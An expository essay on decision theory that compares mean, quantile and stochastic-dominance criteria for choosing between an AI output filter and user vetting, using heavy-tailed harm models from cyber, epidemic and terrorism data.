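# Mean, quantile and tail criteria for choosing an AI deployment safeguard when harms are heavy-tailed

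## The decision: choosing a safeguard from evaluation results

Statistical decision theory studies how to choose among several actions when the best one depends on uncertain facts and a sample gives some evidence about those facts. Abraham Wald developed it from 1939 onwards and set it out in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Economists apply it to the choice between two medical treatments after a clinical trial. A developer or regulator choosing a safeguard for an AI system after safety tests faces a problem of the same form.

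Wald compared ways of making such choices by their average loss. Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov argue in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) that there is no compelling reason to look at the average alone. They suggest looking at quantiles too. A quantile is the level that loss stays at or below with a stated probability, such as 95%. The average and a quantile can differ greatly when harms are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large harms are rare but not rare enough to ignore, as may well be true of harms from AI. Averaging a catastrophe with thousands of harmless cases might then obscure it, and a quantile might not reflect it at all.

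Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It can protect the model in one of two ways. A filter would screen every answer for attack code. Vetting would restrict security questions to users whose identity the company has checked. Vetting is harder to get around, but it also keeps some honest engineers from finding and repairing flaws, so it brings some harm of its own. Testers try 50 times to get past the filter and count their breaches. Then the company has to pick. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

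*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behavior under untested conditions. This inference needs a sample large enough to tell signal from noise, test inputs that resemble real use, and results that carry over beyond the particular tests. For the first of these, fifty attempts may be too few, and the company could easily draw a misleading sample. In fifty attempts, a filter that lets through 2% of attacks will produce three or more breaches about 8% of the time, and a filter that lets through 10% will produce two or fewer about 11% of the time.

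### Wald's framework

The framework starts from a list of states of nature. A state is one possible truth about everything that matters to the decision and that the decision maker does not know. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls this a list of "known unknowns" and warns that decision theory does not try to deal with possibilities nobody has thought to list. This limitation matters for AI. The example has only two states. If the filter is sound, it lets through 2% of attacks and the breaches do little damage. If it is weak, it lets through 10% and the breaches occasionally do enormous damage.

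The loss, L(s, d), is the harm that results from decision d when s is the true state. In this example, the filter's loss is $10 million a year if it is sound and $100 million a year if it is weak. The loss from vetting is $20 million a year in the first state and $30 million a year in the second. So the filter is the better choice only if it is sound.

Wald's example is an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing the proportion of defective units, because checking every unit would cost too much. The loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true proportion and the break-even proportion, and the loss from a correct decision is zero. In the safeguard example, even a correct decision has some loss, because the better safeguard still lets some harm through.

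Each state must specify how much harm follows and also a sampling distribution, which gives the probability of each evaluation result the testers might get if that state were true. Here the distribution is binomial, with 50 attempts and a breach rate of 2% or 10%, depending on the state. One could add a worse state in which the filter stops 98% of the testers' attacks but only 90% of real attackers'. The test results would have the same distribution as for a sound filter, so running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) count it as a merit of Wald's approach that the user has to confront such gaps between the source of the data and the setting of interest.

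We evaluate decision rules. A decision rule is a plan, which the company fixes before testing, for what to deploy after each possible result. Two examples are "deploy the filter if there are at most two breaches, otherwise use vetting" and "use vetting whatever happens". A rule only has to connect data to an action. It need not involve any conclusion about which state is true, as Manski (2021) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. Once the results are in, the rule leads to one definite choice. Before then, the results are random, so the choice and the loss are too.

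Wald's measure of a rule in a given state is the mean of that random loss:

R(s, rule) = E_s[L(s, rule(sample))]

E_s stands for an average over all the samples the testers might have drawn in state s, each weighted by its probability. If the filter is weak and the company follows the two-breach rule, the testers find three or more breaches in 88.8% of samples, so the company uses vetting and the loss is 30. In the other 11.2%, the company deploys the weak filter and the loss is 100. The mean loss is 0.888 × 30 + 0.112 × 100, or about 37.8.

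Wald called this quantity the risk of the rule. He also added the expected cost of the experiment, which we can set to zero here because the 50 tests are taken as given. Dominitz and Manski give a simpler formula for the case of two options. Mean loss equals the smaller of the two losses plus the error probability times the gap between them, where the error probability is the chance of drawing a sample that leads to the worse safeguard. For the weak filter that gives 30 + 0.112 × 70, which is 37.8, as before.

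### Choosing among rules

If the company chose by tossing a coin, its mean loss would be 15 with a sound filter and 65 with a weak one, compared with 10.8 and 37.8 under the two-breach rule. The coin toss does worse in both states, so nobody who judges rules by mean loss has a reason to use it. Wald called a rule inadmissible if some other rule has a mean loss at least as low in every state and strictly lower in at least one. Any other rule is admissible.

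Throwing out inadmissible rules is uncontroversial, but it seldom leaves just one. None of the four rules below beats another in both states.

| Rule | Mean loss, sound filter | Mean loss, weak filter | Largest mean loss | Largest regret | Average with 10% on "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the filter | 10.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 19.0 |
| Filter if at most 2 breaches | 10.8 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 7.8 | 13.5 |
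| Filter if at most 1 breach | 12.6 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| Always vetting | 20.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

The last three columns correspond to the three standard ways of choosing, and each one favors a different rule.

The Bayesian approach is to assign each state a probability before testing and choose the rule with the lowest mean loss, weighted by those probabilities. The company should use the two-breach rule if it gives the weak state a 10% chance, but switch to the one-breach rule if it puts the chance above about 25%. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defense of this approach, deriving it from axioms about consistent choice. The difficulty is justifying the 10%. Dominitz and Manski find the criterion appealing if there is a credible basis for the prior probabilities "but not otherwise".

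Wald studied the minimax criterion for cases without a prior. Under this criterion, the company chooses the rule with the smallest mean loss in its worst state. Here that rule is to choose vetting regardless of the test results, because the loss from vetting never exceeds 30, while any rule that sometimes deploys a weak filter has a mean loss above 30 in the weak state. Manski and Tetenov show that in choices between two treatments the criterion typically leads to a rule that ignores the data, and they report that researchers have dismissed it as unpalatable for that reason.

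Savage also thought minimax too pessimistic, and in a 1951 review of Wald's book he suggested judging rules by regret, which is the loss of a rule minus the loss of the best choice in the same state. If the filter is weak, the best choice has a loss of 30, so the two-breach rule has a mean regret of 7.8. Under minimax regret, the company picks the rule whose largest regret over all states is smallest. Among these four, that is the one-breach rule, whose largest regret is 2.6. Unlike minimax loss, this criterion doesn't count harm against a rule if no safeguard would have prevented it. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) note in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* that the two criteria coincide when the best choice in every state has zero loss, as in standard hypothesis testing.

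Armstrong and colleagues also revive a neglected argument of Savage's for minimax. Imagine a group whose members hold every possible prior about the states. The largest mean loss in any state is then also the largest loss any member expects, so if a minimax rule's worst case is small, no member will think the rule a serious mistake. Developers, regulators and outside critics who disagree about how dangerous a model is might accept a testing plan for this reason. But they have to commit to it before seeing the results, because afterwards someone with a strong enough prior will want to back out.

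All three criteria deal with ignorance about the true state, and all three assume that the mean is the right summary of loss within a state. Manski and Tetenov question that assumption. Their quantile criteria replace Wald's mean loss across samples with a quantile of the loss distribution. The 95% quantile is the lowest level that loss stays at or below with probability at least 95%. For the two-breach rule with a weak filter, the loss is 30 in 88.8% of samples and 100 in the rest, so the 80% quantile is 30 and the 95% quantile is 100.

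They use lambda for the quantile, and apply it to loss when they state the general criteria but to welfare when they work through the choice between two treatments. Welfare is loss with the sign reversed, so a small lambda refers to good outcomes when applied to loss and to bad outcomes when applied to welfare. The welfare version is more natural for safety, because lambda is then the tolerated tail probability, and a smaller lambda means more caution. Someone who cares about the worst 5% of cases sets lambda to 0.05 and looks at the 5% quantile of welfare, which is the 95% quantile of loss.

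### Three sources of chance

Wald's mean is an average over the samples an evaluation could produce. In AI policy, "expected harm" usually means something else. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected harm from one kind of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the expected harm per success. All three factors describe the world after release, so the formula does not include chance variation in the evaluation samples.

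Chance also affects what happens after release. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) points out that a deployment choice determines a distribution of outcomes, not a single outcome. The loss of 100 for a weak filter could be the average of many different distributions. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100, attackers who get past the filter do $10 million of damage, and that in the remaining year one of them brings down a payment network and the damage is $9,010 million. The average, in millions of dollars, is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,010 = 100.

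The company could hold the weak state and the filter fixed, average the harm over what might happen in deployment, and report an "expected harm" of $100 million. The tail of that distribution of harm is the one terrible year in a hundred.

It could also hold the weak state and the two-breach rule fixed and average over evaluation samples, which gives Wald's 37.8. The tail is then the 11.2% of samples in which the testers were unlucky and a weak filter passed. The loss in that tail is 100, and the figure of 9,010 does not appear in the distribution.

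Or it could assume the filter has been chosen and average over the two states using its prior, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. This time the tail is the 10% chance that the filter is weak. Whether the filter is weak does not depend on luck in testing or deployment.

Each of these numbers is a valid expected harm, and a worry about "the tail" could refer to any of the three. The catastrophe itself requires a weak filter, a sample that makes the filter look better than it is, and a very bad year. Under the two-breach rule, the probability of all three in a given year is 0.1 × 0.112 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,000. This combination contributes about $1 million to the overall average of $13.5 million in the table.

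People who apply Wald's framework to heavy-tailed deployment harm usually average the harm before using it as L. In the treatment problem that Manski and Tetenov analyze, the welfare from each treatment is the mean outcome over a very large population of patients, and they assume that this mean is finite. Using the mean is reasonable for a drug because millions of patients take it, one patient's outcome does not depend on another's treatment, and good and bad luck roughly cancel. But a company that releases one model for one year gets a single draw from the distribution, and if the payment network goes down, everybody is affected at once. Wald's mathematics does not require L to be an average over deployments, but when it is, nobody can tell from L alone how the harm is divided between ordinary years and terrible ones.

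Losses of $10 million a year for 99 years and $9,010 million in one year give the same L as losses of $100 million every year. Which of the three tails can change the ranking of safeguards under each criterion?

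## What the mean counts when harms are heavy-tailed

If the company averages the harm in deployment to get the loss L, a rare disaster can affect the ranking of safeguards only through that average. How much it affects the average depends on how quickly harms become less likely as they get larger.

### The Pareto law

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto law. Let X be the harm from one incident, in units of the smallest incident worth recording. For any x of at least 1,

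P(X > x) = x^(-a)

The exponent a is the tail index. Incidents above 1,000 are about 32 times rarer than incidents above 100 if a is 1.5, but only about 13 times rarer if a is 1.1. Real harms need not follow the law at smaller sizes. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) uses a broader definition, which only requires the probability to fall in roughly this way far out in the tail.

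The mean of a quantity X that never goes below 1 is 1 plus the area under P(X > x) from x = 1 upwards. Here that area is 1/(a - 1) if a is above 1, so the mean is a/(a - 1). If a is 1 or below, the area and the mean are both infinite.

To find how much of the mean comes from harms above some level x, multiply each harm t above x by its probability density, a·t^(-a-1), and integrate. The result is x^(1-a) · a/(a - 1). Dividing by the mean leaves

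share of the mean from harms above x = x^(1-a)

| Tail index | Mean | Incidents above 100 | Their share of the mean | Half of the mean comes from the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 in 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 8 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.63% | 63% | 1 in 2,048 |

By contrast, in a thin-tailed exponential distribution with the same mean of 11, 0.011% of incidents exceed 100, and they contribute 0.11% of the mean.

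### Does the mean conceal catastrophes?

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that a system can have excellent average performance "while concealing rare but severe failures". This warning could mean that the average leaves catastrophes out, that it gives them too little weight, or that a single number can't show where the harm lies.

Mean harm includes catastrophes, and they can account for most of it. In the payment-network example, the one terrible year in a hundred contributes $90 million of the $100 million average. With a tail index of 1.1, more than 99% of incidents have harms below 100, but together they contribute only 37% of the mean.

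A pass rate does leave the size of a catastrophe out, and Navaie's own example is a 99.9% success rate. This is an average too, but of a score that is either 0 or 1, so a failure that brings down a payment network counts the same as one that wastes somebody's afternoon. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) objects for a similar reason to forecasts that treat a "collapse" or a "disaster" as a yes-or-no event. Under a power law there is no typical disaster. At a tail index of 1.1, incidents above 100 average 1,100, and incidents above 1,000 average 11,000. (The average of a few dozen observed incidents may also contain no catastrophe, but that is a problem with small samples and not with the mean as a criterion.)

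Whether the mean gives catastrophes too little weight is a value judgement. Ranking by the mean treats a 1% chance of losing $9 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $90 million, and people disagree about whether that is right. Someone who thinks the large loss should count for more could, for example, average the square of the harm, but that average can be infinite even when the mean harm is finite. If a harm has tail index a, its square has tail index a/2, so squaring a harm with index 1.5 gives a quantity with index 0.75, which has an infinite mean.

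As the payment-network example showed, a single number can't describe how harm is distributed across incidents. Under the Pareto law with index 1.1, the mean is 11, but half of all incidents do less than 1.9 units of harm and only 7% do more than 11. Someone who cares only about the mean doesn't need to know this, but an insurer or an emergency planner would want to, as would a regulator who thinks that one disaster is worse than many small incidents with the same total harm.

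### When the mean is infinite

At a tail index of 1.1, each tenfold range of harm (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) adds about 79% as much to the mean as the range below it, so the total converges, though slowly. At an index of 1, every range adds the same amount, and below 1, each range adds more than the last, so in both cases the mean is infinite. The oldest example of an infinite mean is the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^(-n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every possible payoff adds one dollar to the mean, but Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

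If the harm from a weak filter has an infinite mean, Wald's framework can't distinguish a rule that deploys one often from a rule that deploys one rarely. The two-breach rule deploys a weak filter in 11.2% of samples, so its mean loss is infinite, but so is the mean loss of a rule that deploys one in a billionth of samples. In the weak state, every rule that ever deploys the filter has infinite mean loss and infinite regret, and a Bayesian who gives that state any positive probability gets an infinite average loss for every such rule. Vetting still has a loss of 30, so minimax, minimax regret and the Bayesian approach all recommend it, whatever the tests find.

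If losses under vetting also have an infinite mean, the company can't use the mean to choose. A safeguard that halves every loss still leaves the mean infinite, so it ties with one that does nothing. Regret becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Collecting more incidents doesn't stabilize the average when the tail index a is below 1. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, notes that the sum of N draws then grows as N^(1/a). At an index of 0.8, the average therefore grows roughly as the fourth root of N, so with ten thousand times as many incidents it would be about ten times higher.

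### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that such infinities matter for policy is about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asks how much people today should give up to secure one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. He calculates this as an average, over all possible futures, of what the extra unit would be worth to the people who get it. The unit is worth more to people who have less, and in the standard utility function he uses, its worth rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

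If the logarithm of future consumption followed a normal distribution with a known spread, this average would be finite. But nobody knows the spread, and economists have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a power-law tail. As disasters get deeper, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, and the average is infinite however many observations there are. (The power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, so the tail of the losses is even heavier than in any Pareto law.)

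Weitzman then made the average finite by putting a floor under consumption, which he tied to how much people would pay to avoid death or the end of civilization. The floor is 1% of present consumption if that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, the average grows without limit as this value does, for any fixed amount of data. Nobody knows the right value for a civilization, so the result of the cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on a guess at that value.

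The climate economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), and at greater length in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He objected, for example, to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad, because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies actually accept tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

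Nordhaus also looked for the heavy tail in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods. The largest declines had Pareto exponents between about 2.3 and 4.5. He reckoned that an exponent of 3 would give an infinite average only for people more averse to risk than economists normally observe. He added that ice-core records imply that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12 °C of warming, and he cited a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that such a limit rules out an infinite average.

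Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered the earlier version. He agreed that most decisions avoid the problem because they put only a small part of society's wealth at risk, and that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail. But the resulting finite number depends heavily on how the tail is cut. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same utility function in all his own models.

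Nordhaus shows that a heavy tail alone does not make the mean unusable, and he proposes a useful test. The planner finds the best decision for events down to some probability, then includes rarer events and checks whether that decision settles down. With a tail index of 1.5, ignoring incidents rarer than 1 in 1,000 leaves out 10% of the mean, and ignoring those rarer than 1 in a million leaves out 1%. With an index of 1.1, the figures are 53% and 28%. The best decision therefore converges, but only after the planner has considered events that nobody has ever seen. With an index below 1, it need not converge at all.

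His best point for choosing a safeguard may be that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they have no bearing on which policy to choose. Likewise, a catastrophe that would happen under both the filter and vetting should drop out of the comparison. For that to happen, the company has to subtract the two losses event by event before averaging, because the difference between two infinite means is undefined.

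### Does a cap on harm solve the problem?

An obvious reply to all of this is that real harm is bounded. There is only so much money to lose and there are only so many people to kill. This is true, and a cap does make the mean finite. If harm above a cap C counts as C, the mean for an index below 1 is

1 + (C^(1-a) - 1)/(1 - a)

At a tail index of 0.8, the mean harm is about 75 with a cap of one million and about 311 with a cap of one billion. The entire difference comes from the roughly 1 in 63,000 incidents with harms above one million. Assuming that harms above the cap never happen, instead of counting them as equal to the cap, lowers the two means to about 59 and 248.

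Suppose one unit is $1,000 and a company can lose no more than its $1 billion in assets. Its average loss per incident is then $75,000. If the public can lose up to $1 trillion, the average harm is $311,000. A safeguard that costs $150,000 for each incident it prevents is therefore worth buying for the public but not for the company. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives limited liability as one of the few cases in which expected utility can still compare losses that have infinite means. However, others still bear the losses above the company's limit.

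Some harms have a natural cap. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in 72 epidemics since 429 BC and found a tail so heavy that the mean appears to be infinite. Since no disease can kill more people than are alive, they set the cap at the world population, then 7.7 billion. They transformed the bounded scale into an unbounded one, fitted the power law there and converted back. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, this gave a mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million for a plain average of the recorded ones. Corral objects that such results also depend on how the tail decays near the cap, which one cannot simply assume. Even the cap is hard to determine for an AI system that could damage many sectors at once.

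### How heavy are the tails of real harms?

AI misuse could enlarge several kinds of harm for which researchers have estimated tail indices. (Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which is the tail index plus one.)

For cyber losses, Chen and Wang cite earlier tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7. The newest estimate, from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues' *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), is similar. They used a language model to identify insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause, which gave them more than 150 events with at least two victims each. The best-fitting density exponent was 1.74, which gives a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. They expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, the MOVEit breach, about once in 206 years, and estimate that it would cost $200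 billion. They find this fairly reassuring because two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more.

The mean is less reassuring because most of the expected loss comes from events larger than any in the data, if the fit holds at those sizes. Henderson and colleagues assume that an event the size of MOVEit causes $2 billion in losses. Multiplying the loss from each size of event by its estimated frequency gives about $0.5 billion a year at that size, $0.7 billion at ten times the size, $1 billion at 100 times and $2.2 billion at 1,000 times.

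It may not hold. The researchers counted victims because insurance payouts don't reveal the full economic loss, and the loss per victim may well fall as events grow. A log-normal distribution, which has a heavy tail but a finite mean, fitted slightly better than the power law, though not significantly. People also react during an event, as when companies that heard about the NotPetya attack of 2017 switched off their computers before the malware could reach them.

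The estimates for epidemics are even less certain. Cirillo and Taleb's fit implies a tail index of about 0.62, but it uses only the roughly 25 epidemics above their threshold, and an index above 1 is little more than one standard error away. Corral reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and got 0.34 when he included everything above about 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above about 360,000, and more than 1 for the very largest. A log-normal distribution would produce this drift, whereas a true power law should give a stable index, and simulated log-normal data looked the same as the real data in every test. The record also has large gaps. It lists only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but about one epidemic every two years since 2000.

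Even with a log-normal tail, the expected harm can be very large. Corral estimated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The same data give a historical average of 21 million, 109 million under the fitted log-normal distribution, and infinity under a power law with an index below 1. The largest epidemics dominate the mean in all three cases.

Terrorism appears to have a lighter tail. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) covers 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2008. Among those that killed at least ten people, the density exponent is 2.4 ± 0.2, so the tail index is about 1.4 and the mean is finite. That index would imply that attacks killing at least 1,000 people make up 0.16% of attacks above the ten-death threshold and account for 16% of the deaths. For wars, *On the Frequency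 of Severe Terrorist Events*, by Aaron Clauset and colleagues (2007), cites an exponent of about 2, which gives a tail index of about 1, the border between a finite and an infinite mean. The same paper warns that terrorism models of the time would predict a thin tail if adapted to forecast severity, and so would badly underestimate future casualties.

All of these records describe a world in which advanced AI played little or no part. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have not anticipated many of the catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. AI might only make attacks more frequent, which would raise the total harm without changing the tail index. Or it might let small groups do what only large ones can do now, which would make the largest attacks more common relative to the rest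 and lower the index. A fall from 1.5 to 1.1 would nearly quadruple the mean harm per incident and make incidents above 100 six times as common.

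## Stochastic dominance: where mean and quantile rankings must agree

Some comparisons between safeguards come out the same whether one looks at means or at quantiles. Suppose the company adds free monitoring to the weak filter. In the one terrible year in a hundred, this halves the damage from $9,010 million to $4,505 million, and it changes nothing in the other 99. Everyone who prefers less harm will want the monitoring. Stochastic dominance is the general form of this comparison. Loss distribution A dominates loss distribution B if

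P(A > x) ≤ P(B > x) for every threshold x, and P(A > x) < P(B > x) for at least one x

Plotted against x, these exceedance probabilities form a falling curve. A dominates B if A's curve is never above B's and is somewhere below it. (Many papers on losses use the word the other way round, so that the larger loss dominates.)

### Two equivalent descriptions

Manski and Tetenov use two older theorems about dominance. In the first, A dominates B if and only if A's loss is no higher than B's at every quantile and lower at some quantile. In the second, A dominates B if and only if every increasing function of loss has a mean no higher under A than under B, and at least one has a lower mean under A, provided these means are finite.

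To see why, we can rank each distribution's outcomes from mildest to worst and pair them by rank, so that the mildest 1% of A is matched with the mildest 1% of B, and so on. If A dominates B, A's loss is never larger than B's in any pair, which is the quantile condition. An increasing function preserves that order, so its average can't be higher under A. The converse follows from the function that equals 1 when loss is above x and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the probability that loss exceeds x, so if the mean is no higher under A than under B for every x, A's exceedance curve is never above B's.

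The increasing functions include the square of the harm and a function that equals 1 if the harm exceeds $1 billion and 0 otherwise. People who disagree about how much worse a large disaster is than a small one will therefore still agree on which safeguard is better when one dominates. Dominance can also hold when the mean is infinite. For example, a safeguard that halves every loss has a lower loss at every quantile, even if the mean remains infinite.

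So the mean and a quantile can rank two safeguards in opposite orders only if the two curves cross. In the weak state, vetting loses $30 million every year, while the filter loses $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $9,010 million in the other. The curves cross because the filter is less likely to lose more than $20 million (1% against 100%) but more likely to lose more than $50 million (1% against 0%). Vetting has the lower mean loss ($30 million against $100 million), but the filter has the lower 95% quantile ($10 million against $30 million). At the 99.5% quantile, vetting is lower again ($30 million against $9,010 million).

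Even when their loss distribution functions don't cross, two options can have the same quantile but different means. Adding free monitoring to the filter lowers its mean loss from $100 million to about $55 million, but the 95% quantile is $10 million with or without it.

### Dominance between decision rules

Manski and Tetenov think it evident that a ranking of decision rules should respect stochastic dominance, and they use it to redefine Wald's notion of admissibility. They call a rule inadmissible if another rule's loss distribution across evaluation samples is at least as good in every state and dominates in at least one. When mean losses are finite, any rule that is inadmissible in this sense is also inadmissible in Wald's. The reverse doesn't hold in general, so a decision maker who relies on dominance alone may have to keep rules that Wald's definition would exclude.

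When a rule chooses between two safeguards and L is already an average over deployments, the two tests give the same answer. In each state, the rule can produce only two losses, one for the better safeguard and one for the worse. The probability of exceeding any level between those losses is the rule's error probability, meaning its chance of choosing the worse safeguard. Outside that range, every rule has the same exceedance curve. The curves of two rules can therefore differ only in the height of one step, so they cannot cross. A rule is inadmissible under either test exactly when another rule has error probabilities at least as low in every state and lower in at least one.

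If the company looked only at the first 25 of its 50 tests and deployed the filter after at most one breach, it would wrongly reject a sound filter in 8.9% of samples and wrongly deploy a weak one in 27.1%. Using all 50 tests and allowing at most two breaches lowers these error probabilities to 7.8% and 11.2%, so a company that respects dominance has no reason to ignore the other 25 tests. Allowing at most one breach in all 50 tests gives error probabilities of 26.4% and 3.4%, so neither this rule nor the two-breach rule dominates the other.

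Both kinds of error count equally in this test. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for medical device trials conventionally allows a 5% chance of one kind and up to 20% of the other. Manski and Tetenov call such unequal treatment illogical from the perspective of statistical decision theory.

This result depends on averaging harm over good and bad years before comparing the rules. If the company keeps those years separate, the possible losses in the weak state are $10 million, $30 million and $9,010 million. The one-breach rule then no longer dominates the two-breach rule in that state, even though it deploys the weak filter less often. The two-breach rule is less likely to lead to more than $20 million of harm (88.9% against 96.7%), because the weak filter usually does little damage, but more likely to lead to more than $50 million (0.11% against 0.03%). Error probabilities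 are therefore enough to rank the two rules only for someone who already accepts the mean as the summary of deployment harm.

### Doses and half measures

The two tests also disagree when the company can choose how strict to be. Suppose it can vet any share of security questions. Vetting all of them would save $20 million if there are many attackers and waste $20 million if there are few. An indicator correctly identifies whether there are many or few 70% of the time.

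If the company follows the indicator and vets everything or nothing, it saves $14 million on average when attackers are numerous and wastes $6 million on average when they are few. If it always vets half the questions, it saves $10 million in the first case and wastes $10 million in the second. Vetting half is worse on average in both states, so Wald would discard it. But in the 30% of samples where the indicator is wrong, following it saves nothing when attackers are numerous and wastes the full $20 million when they are few. Vetting half does better in those samples, so the loss curves cross in both states.

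No rule dominates the rule of always vetting half the questions. To dominate it, a rule would have to vet at least half after every reading, in case attackers are numerous, and at most half, in case they are few, so it too would vet exactly half every time.

Dominance can still eliminate many rules for choosing a dose if the data satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio condition. Under this condition, as the reading rises, so does the ratio of its likelihood when a higher dose helps to its likelihood when the dose makes no difference. When a higher dose does harm, the ratio must fall instead. A reading that equals the true benefit plus normally distributed noise satisfies the condition.

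For continuous data of this kind, Manski and Tetenov prove that for every rule there is another that never lowers the dose as the reading rises and does at least as well in every state, in the sense of stochastic dominance. The new rule takes the doses that the original would give in the break-even state and reassigns them so that higher readings get higher doses. This changes nothing in the break-even state. In states where a higher dose is better, high readings are more common, so the new rule gives high doses more often. The result does not rule out always vetting half, because that rule's dose never falls as the reading rises.

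### Estimating several averages at once

The most famous case of inadmissibility comes from estimation. An analyst has one measurement of each of three unknown averages, x = (x1, x2, x3), with independent normal errors of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the three squared errors. The usual estimator just reports x, and its mean loss is 3 whatever the true values are. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), gave an estimator with a lower mean loss in every state. For three averages it is

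estimate = (1 - 1/|x|²) · x, where |x|² = x1² + x2² + x3²

This usually pulls the measurements towards zero. The mean loss is 2 if all three true values are zero and about 2.6 if they are all 1, and it rises towards 3 as they move further from zero. In Wald's terms, the usual estimator is inadmissible.

Manski and Tetenov simulated 100 million samples with all three true values at zero. The two loss curves cross at a loss of about 12, and the James-Stein estimator is more likely than the usual estimator to exceed any given loss above that point. They present this as convincing evidence, not as proof. When the true values are zero, a short calculation confirms the result, using a loss of |x|² for the usual estimator and |x|² - 2 + 1/|x|² for the James-Stein estimator, where |x|² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

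| Chance of a loss above | Usual estimator | James-Stein | Positive-part James-Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| 12 | 0.74% | 0.80% | 0.30% |
| 20 | 0.017% | 0.26% | 0.007% |

When a sample lands very close to zero, the estimator shrinks too far and reverses the sign of every component, as Maruyama and Strawderman note. If |x|² is 0.04, it multiplies the measurements by -24, and the loss is about 23 instead of 0.04. For large t, the probability of a loss above t falls as t^(-1.5), so the loss has a power-law tail of index 1.5 even though the data are normal and the mean loss is lower.

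The positive-part version removes this problem by replacing a negative multiplier with zero. Manski and Tetenov tried other true values and found that it dominated the usual estimator at all of them, so they could not rule out that it always does. But Hwang (1985), in *Universal Domination and Stochastic Domination*, had already proved that no positive-part James-Stein estimator dominates the usual one in every state for normal data of this kind, whatever the number of averages. The curves must therefore cross for some true values, probably at losses too rare for the simulations to show. Pulling the estimates towards zero increases the loss when the true values are far from zero and an unlucky sample is much nearer to it.

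Brown and Hwang (1989), in *Universal Domination and Stochastic Domination*, then proved that no estimator of any kind dominates the usual one here, so the usual estimator is admissible by dominance even though it is inadmissible by mean loss. James and Stein had shown that other estimators also have lower expected loss under many other loss functions, including some bounded ones, but no single estimator improves on the usual one under every increasing function of the error. The result is specific to this setting. Hwang found positive-part estimators that do dominate when the errors follow a t distribution and there are at least three averages, and Brown and Hwang found that the usual estimator can be dominated when there are enough measurements and they are correlated or differ in precision.

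### Dividing deployments between safeguards

A company could protect all its deployments with one safeguard or divide them among several safeguards, so that one failure affects only some deployments. When harms have infinite means, the mean can't rank these options, but stochastic dominance sometimes can. Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) that spreading exposure over several such losses can be worse than bearing one of them in full.

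The theorem requires losses with the same distribution, which must be Pareto with a tail index of 1 or below, or belong to a somewhat wider class of infinite-mean distributions. The losses must also be independent or satisfy a weak form of negative dependence. If the company spreads its exposure across such losses in any proportions, the combined loss is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above the minimum loss.

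Splitting deployments evenly between two safeguards halves the harm from each failure, but either safeguard can fail. Far out in a tail with index a, halving a loss multiplies its chance of exceeding a threshold by 2^(-a). Having two such losses roughly doubles that chance, so splitting multiplies it by about 2^(1-a) overall. This factor is about 1.2 at the index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues estimated for cyber events, but about 0.76 at an index of 1.4, as for terrorist attacks. At an index of 0.5, the 90% quantile of loss is 100 with one safeguard and 199.5 with an even split.

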